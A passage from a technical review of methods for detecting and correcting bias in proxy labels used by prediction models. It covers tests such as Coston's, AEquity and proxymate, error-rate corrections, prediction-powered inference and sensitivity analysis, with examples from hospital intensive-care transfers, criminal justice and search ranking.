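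The model failed the test for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of applicants. A second model, which Coston had trained to hide race, also failed. Both models would have passed without the calibration step. About half of the applicants had above-median grades, but 93% were White, so an uncalibrated score looked like a poor prediction of race even when it contained information about race.

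Even after calibration, log losses for outcomes with different frequencies are not fully comparable. A model that uses no information about the applicants and gives each one a 93% chance of being White has an average log loss of about 0.25. The same approach gives a loss of about 0.69 for an outcome that half of the applicants have. Race would therefore look better predicted than grades even if the scores contained no information about either.

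Another result in the paper suggests that this matters in practice. About 8% of applicants were in the highest family income category. The model predicted this category hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54, but it did not pass the test because, for 92% of applicants, its loss was lower on this category than on grades. The concern about race has better support, because the model's AUROC was 0.89 for race and between 0.63 and 0.76 for the permissible outcomes, and AUROC does not depend on how common an outcome is.

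In the criminal-justice example, Coston tested whether COMPAS scores predict re-arrest within two years better than they predict being under 25 or being Black. The scores failed the test for age (p ≈ 1), though the difference in frequency between re-arrest and being under 25 may have contributed, since fewer than a third of the defendants were under 25. They narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025, adjusted for two tests. Even a clear pass would have shown only that the scores predict re-arrest better than they predict race, not that they predict offending better.

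Coston does not apply the test to operating conditions, but one could do so by making an operational variable the impermissible outcome. For a model of deterioration on hospital wards, the permissible outcome might be death or organ support within a day, and the impermissible one might be whether intensive care had a free bed. If the model predicted free beds at least as well as it predicted death or organ support, it might have learned about capacity instead of illness.

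In this extension, the test could be far too easy to pass if the two outcomes differ in frequency. Suppose 1% of patients die or need organ support and a bed is free half the time. A model that predicted only these base rates would have a loss of about 0.06 on the permissible outcome and 0.69 on free beds. Almost any model would pass unless it predicted free beds nearly perfectly. The developer could instead define the impermissible outcome as the emptiest 1% of hours, so that both outcomes are equally common.

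Passing the test would also not rule out an effect of capacity on the scores. A model can predict illness better than it predicts free beds and still rank two patients in the wrong order because of bed availability. The permissible outcome cannot be the suspect label, since a model trained on transfers would probably predict transfers well whatever their cause.

### AEquity

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a measure for checking whether a label picks out similar people in different groups. AEquity uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it. The researchers train the network on samples of increasing size from each group and record how the reconstruction error falls. They use the shape of that curve to estimate how many cases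 the network needs to learn the group's patterns. A higher estimate means the group is harder to learn, for example because its members vary more.

The researchers tested AEquity on 1,024 patients from the health-cost data, about 3% of those available, half of them Black and half White. They compared three labels: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. Among patients at high risk of high total costs, the AEquity values for Black and White patients differed by 0.47 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.52). The scale is base-2 logarithmic, so the network would need roughly 39% more cases from one group than from the other. For chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant (−0.04 to 0.16). The results from this small sample therefore supported using chronic conditions as the label, which Obermeyer and colleagues also favoured.

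Among low-risk patients, the differences were significant for all three labels but smallest for chronic conditions. Gulamali and colleagues suggest that changing the label may leave other kinds of bias in the data.

AEquity measures whether the selected patients look alike, not whether the label measures need equally well for both groups. Two groups with different illnesses could look different even under a perfect label. For example, in the paper's results on a national health survey, the values for Black and White participants differed by 1.00 when the label was death within one year, more than twice the difference for total costs. Gulamali and colleagues interpret this as label bias and prefer death within five years, for which the difference was 0.60. But death is among the most reliably recorded outcomes, so a real difference between the groups seems at least as likely.

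A developer could use AEquity to compare patients from busy and quiet hospitals in the same way, although the paper does not do so. AEquity would not show what caused any difference. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot confirm poor access to care as the cause when the data contain no information about access.

### Moving the model to another site

If a model has learned one hospital's routines, it should do worse at a hospital with different ones. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested this with models that used intensive-care records from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay to predict death in hospital. Pike trained them on 7,762 patients from one institution and tested them on 21,682 later patients there and on 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals.

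The simplest of the three main models used mostly the latest measurements. The second added changes in those measurements over time. The third also used their timing and frequency, which depend on staff routines as well as illness.

| Features | AUROC at the same institution | AUROC at the other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Latest values and trends | 0.870 | 0.819 |
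| Latest values, trends, and timing and frequency | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in the measurements improved predictions everywhere. The timing and frequency of the measurements helped at the original institution but gave no clear benefit elsewhere. When Pike weighted the other hospitals equally, adding timing and frequency made the predictions slightly but significantly worse by log loss.

By contrast, models trained on the many hospitals did benefit from timing and frequency when Pike applied them to the single institution, even with the training data reduced to 7,762 patients. Pike suggests that training on varied routines may keep a model from relying on one hospital's routines. The datasets also differed in their patients and in how they defined some variables, so the study cannot isolate the effect of varied routines.

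A developer with only one site can imitate a change of routine by deleting measurements. When Pike randomly removed three quarters of the measurements, models that used timing and frequency did worse than models that did not. Retraining on equally sparse records restored the advantage of using timing and frequency, which suggests that the problem was the mismatch between training and use. But nurses do not skip measurements at random, so a busy ward might affect a model differently.

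Pike's label was death, so the study tests whether the features reflect operating conditions, not whether the label is confounded. To test the label, a developer would have to train a model on a suspect label, such as transfer to intensive care, and evaluate it at another hospital. If its predictions were too high at a hospital with fewer beds, the cause could be the number of beds or healthier patients. Good performance at the new hospital would not rule out confounding either, because both hospitals might be short of beds at the same times of day.

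### Reference labels and proxymate

A developer who has reference labels can measure the proxy's error directly. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Meta uses to do this. The software organises the checks into four levels.

| Level | Question | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the cases with reference labels resemble the rest? | Average features differ by less than 0.1 standard deviations |
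| Unit | Does the proxy agree with the reference label case by case? | Average error, calibration and AUROC |
| Estimate | Do both give the same overall answer? | The proxy's confidence interval contains the reference estimate |
| Domain | Does the relationship hold in other periods, places or experiments? | The gap between the two varies little |

The first test is whether the labeled sample is representative, because an unrepresentative sample can distort every later check. Meta wanted to know what share of accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but these came from a queue that overrepresented suspicious accounts. They labeled 31.9% of them as scams. Reweighting the sample to resemble all accounts lowered the estimate to 3.0%.

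Before reweighting, one of the three candidate proxies agreed strongly with the experts. Afterwards, the three detected only 17% to 32% of scams, and Meta rejected them all. Meta altered its published figures slightly for confidentiality. A standard correction that treated the reviewed accounts as representative would have given a scam rate of 10.7% with the best-known proxy, a scaled-up version of human review.

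Even the 3.0% is uncertain, because it depends heavily on a few accounts with large weights. A common measure of this problem is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 90 reviewed cases have a weight of 1 and 10 have a weight of 30, the 100 reviews give only about as much precision as 17 equally weighted ones. A hospital that reviewed mainly the records of patients who triggered an alert could have the same problem.

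A proxy that is imprecise for individual cases can still be useful for evaluating changes in experiments. Meta wanted to predict customers' failure to pay, which takes at least 60 days to measure. Its proxy was imprecise for individual cases, but it showed the same direction of effect as the final outcome in 23 of 27 comparisons from 22 experiments. Meta therefore uses it to decide whether a change helps or harms, but not to measure by how much.

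The domain level is the most relevant to operating conditions. Suppose doctors carefully judge a random sample of cases at each of 12 hospitals. If transfers to intensive care understate the rate of severe illness by 2 percentage points where beds are plentiful and by 8 where they are scarce, the difference is strong evidence that beds affect the label. With fewer than five domains (here, hospitals), the software warns that the results are unreliable. The comparison shows only whether the two measures agree, so the developer still has to show that capacity caused the gap and that the doctors' judgements do not also depend on capacity.

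### Evaluation when many outcomes are missing

Reference labels may exist only for patients whom staff chose to test, and the hospital that wants to use the model may have no labels at all. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate a model's error in this situation. Their method requires outcomes for some patients at the original hospital but only features for patients at the new one.

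Let L be the model's error for a patient, and let D be 1 if the original hospital observed the outcome and 0 if not. The average error at the new hospital is then

E_old[ (p_new(X) / p_old(X)) · (D / π(X)) · L ]

The average is over all patients at the original hospital. The first fraction compares how common patients with features X are at the two hospitals, and π(X) is the chance that the original hospital observed such a patient's outcome. If a kind of patient is twice as common at the new hospital as at the original, and the original hospital tested a quarter of them, each tested patient counts eight times.

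Large weights make this estimate unstable, so Ulichney and Coston also predict the error from the features of each patient at the new hospital and use the tested patients to correct that prediction. This makes the result less sensitive to mistakes in either the weights or the predicted errors.

The method was tested on intensive-care records, with a model trained at one hospital and three other hospitals whose patients differed in age, race or ethnicity. When the outcomes were simulated, so that the true error was known, the method had the least bias at all three. Methods that corrected only for the missing outcomes or only for the difference in patients could be badly wrong.

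They then used four real outcomes that depend on laboratory tests, such as high troponin, a sign of heart damage. Correcting only for missing outcomes gave a much lower error than their method did for low blood oxygen at one hospital and for a marker of heart failure at two. Nobody knows the true error in these cases, because untested patients have no results.

The method assumes that the features capture everything that influenced both the testing and the outcome. When Ulichney and Coston simulated a hidden influence on both, every method they compared became more biased as that influence grew. The method also assumes that every kind of patient had some chance of being tested and that the original hospital treated patients like those at the new one.

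The method also assumes that patients with the same features have the same chance of the outcome at both hospitals. That assumption may be reasonable for a laboratory result, but it fails for transfers to intensive care if one hospital has more beds. The method corrects for missing outcomes but can't correct for the effect of operating conditions on the outcomes themselves.

### Data needed and limits of a pass

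| Test | Data needed | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Operational variables in logs | Cases and the conditions at the time | That unlogged or constant conditions have no effect |
| Calibration on several proxies | At least one proxy without the bias | That the proxies do not share an error |
| Coston's test | A permissible and an impermissible outcome | That the permissible outcome matches the target, or that the scores ignore the impermissible one |
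| AEquity | Groups and candidate labels | That the label measures need equally well in each group |
| Moving the model | A site with different routines | That both sites do not distort the label in the same way |
| proxymate | Reference labels | That the reference labels are right |
| Ulichney and Coston's estimate | Some outcomes from the old site and features from the new one | That the recorded outcomes match the target |

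## Correcting a label or a model when the target is not observed

The best remedy for a confounded proxy label is often to train on a different label, such as chronic conditions instead of spending. When no better label exists, a developer can still correct the old label, or a model trained on it, by using outside information about the label's errors, but the correction is only as good as that information.

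### Error rates for a yes-or-no label

Suppose a hospital uses transfer to intensive care as a label for severe illness. The false-positive rate, a, is the share of patients without severe illness whom staff transfer anyway. The false-negative rate, b, is the share of severely ill patients whom staff do not transfer. If p is the true share of severely ill patients, the records will show

recorded share = (1 − b)·p + a·(1 − p)

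Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (recorded share − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.3, a recorded share of 0.31 gives a corrected share of 0.26 / 0.65 = 0.40. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 article on screening tests.

A more crowded hospital might have equally sick patients but miss half of the severe cases, so b would be 0.5 and the recorded rate of severe cases would be 0.23. Correcting this with the first hospital's error rates gives 0.28, still far below the true rate of 0.40, which the second hospital's own error rates would give. The developer therefore has to estimate a and b separately for each operating condition that affects them, such as each site, or busy and quiet hours.

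The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides by a number below one. Chance variation in the recorded share grows by a factor of about 1.5 at the first hospital and 2.2 at the second. If a and b add up to one, the label contains no information about illness and the formula divides by zero.

Rare outcomes require especially precise estimates of a. Suppose 1% of patients have a condition, a is 1% and b is 30%. The recorded rate will be 1.69%. A developer who believes that a is 0.5% will get a corrected rate of 1.7%, which is no closer to the true 1%. Estimating a to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 checked patients who do not have the condition. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which uses a language model to label online content, sizes its checks on the negative cases for this reason. It also recommends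 selecting the checked cases with the same sampling design as the main estimate, since error rates from a convenience sample may not apply to the other cases.

The formula also works for individual predictions if a and b are the same for everyone in a given condition. It changes the predicted probabilities within one hospital without changing how patients rank by risk, but it can change the ranking of patients from different hospitals. A predicted transfer risk of 31% at the first hospital becomes a 40% risk of severe illness, while 24% at the crowded one becomes 42%.

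### Correcting the training loss

A developer can also build the error rates into training. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, extend a method that Natarajan and colleagues published in 2013. It changes the *loss*, the penalty for a wrong prediction that training tries to minimise. Let L₁ be the penalty for a given prediction if the true answer is yes, and L₀ the penalty if it is no. The corrected penalties are:

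Recorded yes: ((1 − a)·L₁ − b·L₀) / (1 − a − b)

Recorded no: ((1 − b)·L₀ − a·L₁) / (1 − a − b)

A severely ill patient's recorded label is yes with probability 1 − b and no with probability b. Averaging the two penalties with those weights gives L₁, the penalty under a correct label. The same calculation for a patient without severe illness gives L₀. Over many cases, then, training on the proxy label with the corrected loss minimizes the same average penalty as training on the target.

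Guerdan and colleagues let a and b depend on the decision each person received. They reanalysed the data on health-care spending and found that high cost, used as a sign of medical need, had a false-positive rate of 37% and a false-negative rate of 38%. Among patients enrolled in the care programme, the rates were 64% and 13%. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that closer supervision raised the enrolled patients' costs. Selection could also explain the difference, because the hospital used predicted cost to choose whom to consider for the programme.

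The method trains on people who received one decision, such as no enrolment, and gives more weight to those who resemble the people who received the other. It requires records of everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and some chance of either decision for every kind of person. It also assumes that, for a given decision, the label's error rates do not vary with the features. A confounded proxy label violates this assumption unless the developer estimates separate error rates for each operating condition.

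When nobody has measured a and b, Guerdan and colleagues estimate them from *anchors*, which are facts about the true risk:

- If some patients have no risk at all, the lowest predicted chance of a recorded yes equals a.
- If some patients are certain to have the outcome, the highest predicted chance equals 1 − b.
- If outside research gives the true overall rate, it links a and b through the formula for the recorded share.

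Any two of these are enough to find a and b. For example, if the lowest prediction is 0.05, the recorded rate is 0.31 and the true rate is known to be 0.40, then a is 0.05 and 1 − a − b is (0.31 − 0.05) / 0.40 = 0.65, so b is 0.30.

A simulation with 60,000 cases shows how much the results depend on the error rates. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model predicted the true outcome without treatment. The estimated rates come from the first two anchors, which held exactly.

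| a and b | No correction for label error | Corrected, estimated rates | Corrected, known rates | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 40% | 51.4 | 69.1 | 73.7 | 77.1 |
| 10% and 30% | 68.2 | 66.0 | 73.4 | 77.1 |
| 20% and 20% | 75.1 | 66.6 | 72.5 | 77.0 |
| 30% and 10% | 67.8 | 68.4 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| 40% and 0% | 61.9 | 64.6 | 75.0 | 76.9 |

With known error rates, the correction helped in every case except the middle one, where the rates were equal. Equal error rates move probabilities towards 50% but not across it, so the uncorrected model already gave mostly the right yes-or-no answers. With estimated rates, the correction made predictions worse in two of the five cases, even though the anchors were true.

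False anchors do more damage. Guerdan and colleagues also tested corrections on data from a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon, after artificially flipping some outcomes. Nobody in those data was certain to have the outcome, and the highest estimated risk was about 85%. Corrections that relied on the second anchor performed poorly, while those that used the first and third together performed well. In the transfer example, treating a patient with an 85% risk as certain would put b at 0.40 instead of 0.30 and the corrected share at 0.47 instead of 0.40.

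### Combining reference labels with proxy labels

Reference labels can correct an average without any assumption about how the errors arise. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) describes two such methods, of which the better known is *prediction-powered inference*. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. Average the proxy label over all cases.
2. In a random sample with reference labels, average the difference between the reference label and the proxy label.
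3. Add the second figure to the first.

Suppose staff transferred 31% of 10,000 patients to intensive care. Doctors carefully review a random 400 of the patients and judge 41% of them severely ill, whereas staff had transferred 32% of the same 400. Adding this 9-point difference to the 31% gives a corrected estimate that 40% of all the patients were severely ill. Its standard error is about 1.9 points, compared with about 2.4 for an estimate from the 400 reviews alone. Using the transfer records therefore improves precision as much as roughly 240 extra reviews would.

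If the investigators set the sampling probabilities themselves, the corrected estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the proxy is, though a bad proxy makes it less precise. But the correction adds sampling noise, and Darmon and colleagues prove that it increases the average squared error when the proxy is already adequate. For example, if the estimated transfer rate were wrong by only half a point, a correction with a standard error of 1.9 points would usually make the estimate less accurate.

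A developer who suspects that an operational factor affects the label should sample each operating condition separately. If a hospital saw 8,000 patients in quiet hours and 2,000 in busy ones, a simple random sample of 500 would contain only about 100 from busy hours. Reviewing 250 from each gives a better comparison. To estimate the overall rate, the developer can then count each quiet-hour patient 32 times and each busy-hour patient 8 times. These weights are correct because the developer set the sampling rates. Darmon and colleagues contrast them with the potentially very unstable weights that have to be estimated afterwards when the selection process is unknown.

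The sample must also include patients whom the label marks as negative, because reviewing only transferred patients would reveal the false positives but none of the misses. This check is needed even when the total is correct. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) discusses a classifier of LinkedIn job postings that made about 2,700 false positives and 2,500 misses, judged against what employers had entered. These errors nearly cancel in the total, but they can still distort comparisons if the classifier misses some kinds of posting more often than others.

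*Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) notes that standard power calculations can show how many reference labels a developer needs to rule out a given bias. If staff miss 50% of severe cases in busy hours and 30% in quiet hours, the hospital would need about 93 severely ill patients from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 40% of patients are severely ill, it would have to review about 230 patients from each period. If the miss rates were 35% and 30%, it would have to review about 3,400 from each.

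Correcting an average does not correct a model's ranking of patients. To correct the ranking, the developer can train a second model on the reviewed cases to predict the error from the features, then subtract its predictions from the first model's. This needs many more reviews, because the second model has to learn how the error varies, not just its average. Darmon and colleagues warn that no later adjustment of the scores can repair a proxy that ranks cases badly, so the developer would have to replace the proxy or retrain the model.

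### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Outside research sometimes provides error rates even when the developer has no reference labels. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) builds such knowledge into a model through a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what the developer believes about an unknown number before seeing the data. The model has two levels, one for how the features relate to the target and one for how the target produces the proxy label.

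About 29% of Americans with diabetes but no health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If 14% of each group had diabetes, 11.8% of insured people and 9.9% of uninsured people would have a recorded diagnosis, and a model trained on diagnoses would rate the uninsured as healthier.

Mikhaeil and colleagues model each person's diabetes severity as an unobserved quantity that depends on the features. Someone whose severity is above zero has diabetes, but a doctor diagnoses it only if the severity also exceeds a threshold, which is higher for people without insurance. They choose the two thresholds so that the model reproduces the published shares of undiagnosed people, then fit the rest of the model to the diagnoses and predict each person's chance of having diabetes.

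The survey they used includes blood tests, so they could check the predictions. The new model was well calibrated for both groups, while ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk, especially for the uninsured when insurance was a feature. The new model's accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 85.8% for the ordinary models and 86.1% for a model trained on the blood tests. The test favoured the new model because the published shares came from the same national survey. A hospital that used error rates from elsewhere could not expect them to fit as well.

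More data cannot make up for a wrong prior when the records do not determine the number in question. Mikhaeil and colleagues show this with a simple model of arrests, in which the data reveal only the sum

α + βγ

In the sum α + βγ, α is the direct effect of a neighbourhood's policing on arrests, β is the neighbourhood's relationship with offending, and γ is the effect of offending on arrests. If the sum is 0.48 and γ is 0.4, then α could be 0.4 and β 0.2, or α could be 0.2 and β 0.7. Both pairs fit the arrest records equally well, but most of the neighbourhood's association with arrests comes from policing under the first pair and from offending under the second.

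In a simulation, their model predicted offending better than regressions with or without the neighbourhood, and about as well as a model trained on offending itself, but they had centred the priors for β and γ on the true values. A wrong value for either made the predictions less accurate, and a wrong value for β also made the errors vary systematically with policing again. A developer who is unsure of the values can use a wide prior, so that the predictions reflect that uncertainty, or try several values and see how much the predictions change.

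Hierarchical models can also apply what is known about some hospitals to others. Darmon and colleagues cite work by Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues that treats the bias left in a proxy as varying randomly between settings. Suppose reference labels at 12 hospitals show that transfers understate severe illness by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between hospitals. For a thirteenth hospital without reference labels, the model would add about 5 points to the estimate based on transfers, with a margin of at least 4 points either way. This correction is reasonable only if the thirteenth hospital resembles the others, which it might not if it is much more crowded.

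### Whether to omit an operational factor or fix its value

Two remedies from the earlier cases seem to conflict. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that leaving the neighbourhood out of a model trained on arrests can improve its predictions of offending. But to correct intensive-care transfers for free beds, the model was trained with the state of the unit as an input, which was then set to the same value for every new patient.

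In the landlord example, identical flats got five hours of plumbing in the east estate and two in the west. Leaving out the address makes the ranking fair only if no other feature, such as the tenants' phone numbers, reveals the estate. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* suggests also removing features correlated with the estate, but these may contain useful information about the pipes.

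Including the estate and fixing its value deals with the phone numbers. Once the model knows the estate, a phone number adds nothing to its predictions of recorded hours. If the landlord then sets the estate to "east" for every flat, the model predicts five hours for all of them. In general, a model with the factor C fixed at the value c predicts

E[Y | X, C = c] = E[N | X, C = c] + a constant

in the additive case. This ranks cases by need if C is unrelated to need among cases with the same features X.

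Search engines use the same method. People click on the first results partly because they see them first, so a click or a booking is a proxy for relevance that also depends on position. *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search* (2020) describes a model that receives each listing's position in training and a position of zero for every listing when it ranks new results. The model came to rely too much on position, so the developers hid it in a random share of the training examples. However, when the position is hidden, the model can learn its effect through features that correlate with it. *Isotonic Layer* (2026) describes a design in which a separate part of the network handles position during training, and the developers remove that part before use.

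Fixing the factor is not enough when past proxy labels are among the features. Suppose needs now vary between flats, with an average of five hours on both estates and a standard deviation of two. A flat's expected need next year is five hours plus 0.8 times the difference between last year's need and five. The model also receives last year's timesheet. The table compares its predictions for two flats that each needed five hours last year. The flat in the east got five hours and the one in the west got two.

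| What the model receives | East flat | West flat |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's hours and the real estate | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Last year's hours only | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Last year's hours, with the estate fixed at "east" | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Last year's hours plus three in the west, with the estate fixed at "east" | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Setting the model's estate input to east removes only 0.6 of the three-hour error. The model then treats the west flat's two recorded hours as all the work that two resident plumbers found there, so it predicts the hours for a flat with good pipes. The more strongly past need predicts future need, the more of the error remains. To remove the rest, the landlord must also correct the past timesheets, which requires knowing that the west flats lost three hours each.

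With arrests, too, holding the area fixed would give Alan and Brian the same score, as omitting it does, although Brian is expected to offend more. Airbnb's model has a similar weakness because it relied heavily on figures such as a listing's past bookings. A listing that an earlier system placed at the top had more chances to get bookings, and setting its position to zero does not remove that advantage.

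| Situation | Omit the factor | Include it and fix its value |
|---|---|---|
| No other feature reveals the factor | Works | Works |
| Other features reveal the factor but do not depend on it | Leaves error | Works |
| Past proxy labels are among the features | Leaves error | Leaves error, often less |
| The factor also indicates real differences in need | Can lose or distort those differences | Can lose those differences |
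| Nobody recorded the factor | The only choice | Impossible |

As with intensive-care beds, the second remedy needs data on every kind of case at the fixed value of the factor. If the factor affects some kinds of case more than others, the ranking can depend on the value the developer chooses.

### Experts' estimates of what would have happened

Sometimes a past decision makes the target impossible to observe, and records of operating conditions cannot recover it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* studies 2,497 patients who were comatose after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, mostly because doctors had withdrawn life support. Counting these patients as failed recoveries would largely teach a model to predict when doctors withdraw life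 support.

Three to five experts instead read a summary of each uncertain case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven categories, ranging from no chance to more than 50%. The researchers converted the categories to probabilities and averaged them. They then trained neural networks to minimise

loss on observed outcomes + λ × average squared difference from the experts' estimates

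λ sets how much weight the experts get. In some versions, the researchers also gave extra weight to observed failures to recover. The table includes a simpler model, based on decision trees, that used the experts' averages as training labels. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Model | AUROC, observed outcomes | Brier score, observed outcomes | Average difference from experts |
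|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, observed outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Decision trees with expert labels | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16 points |
| Neural network, moderate alignment | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Neural network, strong alignment | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

Aligning the models with the experts barely changed the AUROC but made calibration much worse. Of the patients with observed outcomes, 68% recovered, so predicting a 68% chance of recovery for each of them would have produced a Brier score of 0.218. Both aligned neural networks had worse scores than that. The extra weight on failures contributed, so the experts' labels were not the only cause.

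The models' limited inputs probably also contribute to the conflict. The models received only a few early facts, such as age, heart rhythm and motor response, while the experts read case summaries. If the features distinguished the two groups of patients better, one model could give high chances to the first group and low chances to the second.

Nobody can directly check the experts' estimates for the uncertain patients. If doctors are generally too pessimistic about some kinds of coma, the experts may share the mistake that led to the withdrawal of treatment. A partial check would be to mix in patients whose outcomes are known, without telling the experts, and see how accurate the estimates for those patients are.

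The same approach could help correct labels affected by capacity. A hospital could take the patients assessed when intensive care was full and ask several doctors whether each one needed a bed there, without telling the doctors that none was free. The doctors' own habits would still influence their answers, but the number of beds free that day could no longer do so directly.

### How strong the bias must be to change a conclusion

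When a developer cannot estimate the errors in a label, *sensitivity analysis* can show how large they would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose hospital A transfers 31% of its patients to intensive care and hospital B transfers 23%, and a planner concludes that A's patients are sicker. Assume that both hospitals have a false-positive rate of 5% and that A misses 30% of severe cases, which means that 40% of A's patients are severe cases. The estimate for B then depends on the share of severe cases it misses.

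| Share of severe cases that B misses | Estimated true rate at B |
|---|---|
| 30% | 28% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 51% |

The conclusion that A's patients are sicker is wrong if B misses more than half of its severe cases. Judging whether that is plausible requires evidence from elsewhere. In the British study of patients assessed for intensive care, admissions were a third lower when no bed was free. If B's unit were always full and this reduced the share of severe cases B transfers by the same third, from 70% to 47%, B would miss 53% of them, and its patients would be slightly sicker than A's. If the unit were full only occasionally, A's patients would probably still be sicker.

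*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of analysis for fairness measures. The user draws a causal diagram of how the bias arises, sets a numerical limit on its strength, and adds any other assumptions. A program then searches for the lowest and highest values of the fairness measure that are consistent with the data. It can handle several biases at once, which is useful because their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

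They applied the method to 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to study fairness. By their count, 69% of the datasets had a biased proxy label, and all had at least one of the three problems they examined: proxy label bias, selection bias, and the effects of an organisation's other policies. For many measures, realistic amounts of bias made the range of possible values too wide to be informative. Bias had the least effect on comparisons of how often a model flags each group, and the most on comparisons of how often the flags are correct. That order makes sense for label bias, since the first comparison does not use the label.

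A narrow range is reassuring only if the diagram is right and the limit on the bias is realistic. Fawkes and colleagues leave both to the user, so a developer should justify the limit with outside evidence, such as data on how full units affect admissions, before seeing which limits would preserve the conclusion.
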